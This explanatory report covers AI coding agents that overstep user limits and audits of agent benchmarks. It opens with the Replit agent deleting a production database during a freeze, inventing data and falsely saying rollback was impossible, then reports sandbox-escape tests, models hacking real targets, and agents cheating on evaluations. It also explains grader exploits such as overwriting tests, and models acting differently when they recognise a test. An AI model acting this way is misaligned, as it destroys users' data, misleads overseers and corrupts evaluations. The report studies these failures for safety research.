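Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying out "vibe coding", describing a program in plain language and letting an agent write it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a republished press report, he had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database were on Replit.

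The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another of his rules, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze".

During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had deleted them and had "panicked", and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A language model generates an explanation after the fact the same way it generates any other text, so this one is poor evidence of what went wrong. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide the damage. Coding agents sometimes fill an app with sample records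 just to make it run, but a user who never asked for them may mistake them for real data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. "The rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The news site The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollbacks cover database changes. The agent's false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

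heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. It also explains how the agent could reach the live records at all. Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production, the version that real users depend on.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, NDTV reports, promised a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began separating development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how changes go to the development database and the developer moves them into production by hand. Masad also said Replit was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without putting their code at risk.

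Google's Gemini CLI agent showed the same fault a few days later when it deleted a user's files, according to Vanlightly, a software engineer.

### Limits that nobody states

Lemkin's freeze covered actions as well as code, so it applied to the data even if his rule about code, read very literally, did not. A competent assistant would have understood either instruction as a way of protecting a working system. It would also not have mixed invented people with real ones, and it would have looked for a backup before declaring the data lost, though Lemkin had no reason to mention either.

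Stated and unstated limits call for different improvements. An agent that breaks a stated limit has failed to follow an instruction, which developers can test for fairly easily. To respect an unstated limit, an agent has to work out what the user would say if asked.

No user could write down every such limit. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related problem, which they called the frame problem. They were trying to express in formal logic the information a program needs to plan its actions. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With m facts and n actions, a program might need m × n such statements. For 200 facts and 50 actions, that makes 10,000 statements, nearly all recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

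Later researchers largely dealt with the logical version by having programs assume that a fact stays true unless the description of an action lists it as changing. (Indirect effects still cause trouble. Deleting a table of contacts also breaks every page that displays one, whether or not anybody listed that effect.)

Lemkin's problem concerned what the user wanted rather than what a command would do. An agent may correctly predict that a command will empty a table and still ignore the user's wish to keep it. The agent could use a similar default here and assume that the user wants nothing changed except what the task requires. But an agent building an app has to change thousands of things, and it may be wrong about which changes the task requires.

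### Penalties for side effects

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried to quantify this default with a side-effect penalty, which lowers the agent's reward for causing changes that the task did not call for. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward function. The robot breaks expensive equipment, and correcting the reward function afterwards does not repair the damage.

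Their method gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The agent maximises

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it first took action a. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

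Suppose an agent has to clear an error from a page that lists contacts. Its auxiliary goals are to email every contact and to count the companies in each city. If it does nothing, it could earn 8 on the first and 12 on the second. Deleting the contacts clears the error at once, for a reward of 1, but reduces both figures to 0. Repairing the code takes longer and earns only 0.8, and it slows the counting a little, so that 12 becomes 11. Before multiplying by λ, the penalties are

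(8 + 12) / 20 = 1 for deleting and (0 + 1) / 20 = 0.05 for repairing.

With λ = 0.5, deleting is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and repairing is worth 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775, so the agent repairs the code. With λ = 0.1, deleting is worth 0.9 and repairing 0.795, so the agent deletes the contacts. If λ is above 16, even the repair is worth less than doing nothing.

The formula counts changes in either direction, so it also discourages an agent from gaining abilities. An agent that obtained the password to every system in the company could pursue many goals better than before, and the formula would penalize it for that.

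The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and agents trained this way in simple simulated environments still behaved cautiously and effectively. The agents avoided side effects although nobody had specified what counted as one. This is a major advantage of the method, because no user could list every side effect to avoid.

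In a small simulated world, an agent can learn each Qᵢ by trying actions repeatedly. A coding agent would need to know, for every command, how well it could pursue every other goal afterwards, on a system it may never have seen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method because it requires these calculations, offers no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent does harm. The paper's own version accepts other scoring functions in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ during use, which yields a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A low long-run rate is valuable when mistakes are small, but it does not rule out a single severe one, such as deleting a database.

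The comparison with doing nothing can also mislead, because an agent halfway through moving a database may cause more damage by stopping than by carrying on. The penalty also depends on the agent's beliefs. If a backup could be restored in a minute, a deletion would hardly reduce what the agent could do later, so an agent that wrongly believed in such a backup would receive almost no penalty for deleting everything. An agent could also read a confidential file that the user had forbidden it to read without changing much that the formula measures.

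### How often agents exceed their permissions

Developers now test for such behaviour before releasing a model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions on production systems 25.0% of the time, and Mythos Preview 0.8%. In another test, researchers wrote the beginning of the agent's output. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. Some of the danger evidently comes from how an agent continues after a bad start, much as newer models in Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund continued an older model's drift.

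*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a different kind of limit, the sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers gave agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside, such as a file or a set of credentials. The instructions might urge the agent to hurry or to search widely, but they never authorised it to leave the sandbox.

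Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the company's figures for the second of these, apparently from the same test. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%.

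*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts unauthorised use at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in most of those they did not go on to misuse anything. Anthropic is not certain why misuse fell, but suspects that training on examples of respecting boundaries helped. Mythos 5.2 also often treats audits as tests, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour.

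The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model), and those actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. That rate is low, but a long project contains many completions. If such actions occurred independently and in exactly 0.01% of completions, the chance of at least one in a project of 500 completions would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or almost 5%.

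Security testing has produced more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of an exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Red Sky Alliance reports that across 122 runs the institute counted 19 such actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute warns against treating the count as a rate.

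An agent can also exceed what the user allowed because it has false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. The instructions for these exercises said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An agent misinformed in this way may break a limit it intends to respect, so obedience alone would not have prevented the harm.

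### Better judgement or stronger barriers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the company now gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. If the chance of failure falls from 25% to 0.8%, as it did in the test of destructive actions, but wider access makes the worst failure thirty times as damaging, the expected damage stays almost the same.

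Permissions and backups limit the damage whatever the model does. Lemkin's freeze was evidently only a text instruction, because the forbidden commands still ran. With a separate development database, the same mistake would have destroyed test data instead of production data. Replit's documentation now also describes how to restore a production database to a chosen point in time, which helps if a bad change gets through.

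These barriers have drawbacks. Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email or a leaked file. Someone who has to confirm every command may soon approve them without reading. Moving changes into production by hand takes time. Digital Watch reports that Replit plans to let its agent help manage this step, which could bring back some of the risk that the separation removed.

A permission must also be a rule that software can enforce. Software can block deletions in a particular database, but it can't easily stop an agent from inventing plausible customers or announcing that a rollback is impossible. Preventing those actions requires judgement by the agent or a separate checker.

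Anthropic's sandbox experiments suggest that the two remedies work well together. A system prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits, and told the agent to stop and report when it lacked permission reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The researchers then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check, run before each command, that the command fitted what the user wanted. Unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the other five models.

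If a model ran 1,700 scenarios in such a test once each without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, at the 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for changes a user can undo. For deletions and payments, it makes sense to rely first on barriers that hold even when the model is wrong, and to rely on the model's judgement only where no barrier can cover the risk.

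### What would count as a solution

Lemkin's project would be a good basis for a test. Small business owners would give agents several weeks of work on full copies of their real systems and state limits as casually as they normally do. Before the work began, experienced colleagues would privately list what they expect any competent contractor to leave alone. The organisers would score breaches of the owner's instructions separately from breaches of the private list.

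Some tasks would include a forbidden shortcut. Others would require an alarming but permitted step, such as deleting a duplicate table, so that an agent could not pass by refusing to change anything. Occasionally the agent would be given wrong information, such as a folder of live data labelled as a test copy. The organisers would also damage something and ask the agent what could be recovered, to see whether it checked before answering.

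Human contractors would do the same work with the same access. The organisers would weigh each breach by what it cost to repair and note whether the agent or contractor reported it before anyone asked. A few weeks of work would provide far too little data to estimate how often rare disasters happen. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks requires about 30,000 tasks without a disaster. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from records of ordinary use.

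The problem would be solved if, with every outside barrier removed from the copies, agents completed as much work as careful contractors and caused no more damage by crossing either kind of limit. The agents would have to do this on systems unlike any they had seen in training.

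## Audits of agent benchmarks: when a score misstates progress

An audit checks whether a benchmark's scores measure the intended ability. Some of the scores discussed earlier were misleading. A harness that discarded a model's reasoning lowered its results on ARC-AGI-3, and simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Audits mostly look for faults in the tasks and in the programs that grade them.

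*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks with a three-part checklist. The first part is task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park lacks task validity, because people who cannot handle traffic can pass it. The second part is outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. A driving test lacks outcome validity if the examiner checks only that the car comes back undamaged. The third part covers reporting, such as whether developers publish the grading code, give margins of error and compare agents with simple baselines.

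Most items on the checklist are practical steps for developers, such as cleaning up the environment between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and investigating odd results, like agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure how far particular flaws could shift a score. The table includes an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which they used to show how the checklist can improve a test.

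| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | up to +100 |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing passes some tasks | up to +38 |
| CVE-Bench (computer security) | Grader looks for a command, not its effect | +32.5 |
| KernelBench (programming) | Test inputs vary too little | about +31 |
| WebArena (using websites) | Grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | +1.4 to +5.2 |
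| OSWorld (using the Chrome browser) | Websites have changed since the test's release | −28 |

### Credit for doing nothing

In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses, which leaves the company's database unchanged. Because τ-bench grades the final database, it also passes an agent that returns an empty reply without looking up the ticket or reading the policy. These tasks make up 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

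A working agent does not automatically pass every task that requires no action. The GPT-4o agent scored less than 38%, so it must have failed some of these tasks, perhaps by giving customers what they asked for. The flaw can add at most 38 percentage points to a score, and less if the agent refuses for the right reason. Only 6% of the tasks in τ-bench's online shop have this flaw.

### Graders that accept wrong work

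KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader feeds random numbers to the agent's kernel and to a correct one, then compares the outputs. The grader varied the numbers but not the input's size or memory layout, so kernels that would fail on other inputs still passed. Badly chosen numbers can also hide mistakes. The common function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so if all the test numbers are negative, a kernel that always outputs zero will pass.

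One attack in CVE-Bench makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker can tell from the delay whether the guess was correct. The grader checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the pause command. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by adding it anywhere in a request.

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. An agent could list the files without the password, replace each test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1, and earn a perfect score without solving any tasks.

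This shows what an agent could do, but not that any ranked agent did it. There is better evidence that faulty grading changed published results on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in public software projects. Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 places on one of its leaderboards incorrect. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which one agent's score fell from about 12.5% to 4% after correction for leaked solutions and weak tests.

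Even with such corrections, benchmark scores show that agents have improved in recent years. The best reported score on WebArena rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, far more than a flaw worth 5.2 points can explain. Albayaydh and colleagues also conclude that the leading coding agents of 2026 score meaningfully higher on SWE-bench Verified than those of 2024, even after correction.

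### Answers the model has already seen

Test material in a model's training data can inflate its score even if the tasks and the grader are faultless. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the tasks and solves the others at its true rate p, it scores

m + (1 − m)p.

A model with a true rate of 50% that remembers a fifth of the answers scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

Gemini 3 Deep Think showed an unusually direct sign of this problem when it reasoned about the colours in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt had given them only as numbers. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study that asked whether SWE-bench Verified partly measures memory of the training data. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, where anyone can read the eventual fix.

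### Agents that look for shortcuts

By 2026, agents were trying to exploit such weaknesses themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by having them find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment, subject to stated rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model it checked for cheating attempted it in some runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems.

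More capable models did not cheat more often. Asking models about their cheating was an unreliable check, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often omitted the cheating, so AISI's staff review the records by hand. To the best of their knowledge, cheating has not inflated any result AISI has published, but it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

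*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick set of experiments that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The task was to make a program faster. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the part the grader measured, and tailored its solution to the test cases. A program can score well this way without being much faster in normal use. This was one task, and peralice had raised the target score to make it harder to reach honestly.

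### Six successes in eight tries

An honest success on a fair task can still mislead if the agent would have failed the next time. Suppose an airline's agent handles a certain cancellation correctly in 6 of 8 trials, a success rate of 75%. If four customers make the same request, the airline wants to know how likely the agent is to get all four right. The standard estimate, known as pass^k, is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

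where c is the number of successes in n trials, k is the number of attempts that must all succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Here there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four trials, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 15/70, or 21%.

Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method gives too high a result on average. Eight trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and raising that estimate to the fourth power magnifies an overestimate more than an underestimate.

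Developers sometimes report pass@k instead, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The airline's agent failed only twice, so any four of its trials include a success and its pass@4 is 100%. HiL-Bench reports pass@3 for agents that had to ask questions, so their scores on a single attempt would usually be lower.

The average score also doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. One agent might always solve the same 75% of tasks, while another has a 75% chance of solving each task. Both average 75%, but the first solves 75% of tasks four times in a row and the second only 32%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

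### Whether reliability has risen with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defines twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
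| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, new data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence mean anything? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, a score combining both |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

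Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet many failed when an instruction was reworded.

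The formula for consistency may make the trend look worse than it is. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. If a better model raises the success rate on a hard task from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although any user would prefer the better model. Some of the flat trend could therefore come from tasks that models have only partly learned, though an agent that succeeds half the time is still too unreliable to depend on.

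Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a medium violation (severity 0.5) in 2% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the worst kind (severity 1) in 1% of tasks.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the newest models it tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has published the same measures for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether the large gains in capability since the summer made agents more dependable.

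### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models, cheema reports. The company looked inside the models for signs that they thought they were being tested. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the company judged that this awareness had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. The two sets of percentages measure different things, so they do not form a single trend.

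Models' recognition that they are being tested mainly weakens evidence of good behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this recognition increasingly affects tests that observe a model only from the outside, especially tests for deception. A deceptive model that recognised such a test could behave well until it ended. Tests of ability are affected less, because a model that knows it is taking a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. It could do badly on purpose, though, so a low score is less trustworthy than a high one earned without cheating.

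Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, and a model's belief that nothing is real is a poor excuse for it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

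Models differ in how much they change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A low cheating rate in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

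*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied at OpenAI made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since that sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

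### Scores that are too low

Flawed tests can also understate ability. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those tasks, and agents looked better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

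The same benchmark can therefore give an agent points for doing nothing and mark its correct work as wrong. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Unearned points help weak agents most, since strong ones would have passed those tasks anyway, while wrong answer keys mainly hurt strong agents. Both errors make the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is.

### What a convincing test needs

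A convincing version of the airline test would use requests that real customers made after the models' release, so that no model could have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests resemble ordinary use by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed. This should make it harder for models to distinguish the test from ordinary use.

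The organisers would pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, such as changing a refundable ticket, and an agent would earn credit only for getting both right. Before testing any model, they would run one agent that does nothing and another that prints the whole database. Both should score close to zero, and experienced airline staff should pass almost every task. The organisers would also pay outsiders for every way they found to pass without serving the customer.

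The grader would run on a separate computer and check both what the agent told the customer and what it changed. People would read a sample of the passes and failures. Each agent would attempt every task at least eight times, with different wording and occasional tool faults. The organisers would publish its average score, its pass^4 and its worst violations separately.

The best test of a benchmark would be to compare its scores with how agents perform in later use. If an agent scored 90% and had a pass^4 of 80%, an airline that adopted it should find about the same rates when its staff checked a random sample of cases. The measurement problem would be solved if such predictions held across many kinds of work, including for models whose developers knew about the test and had a strong incentive to train for it.
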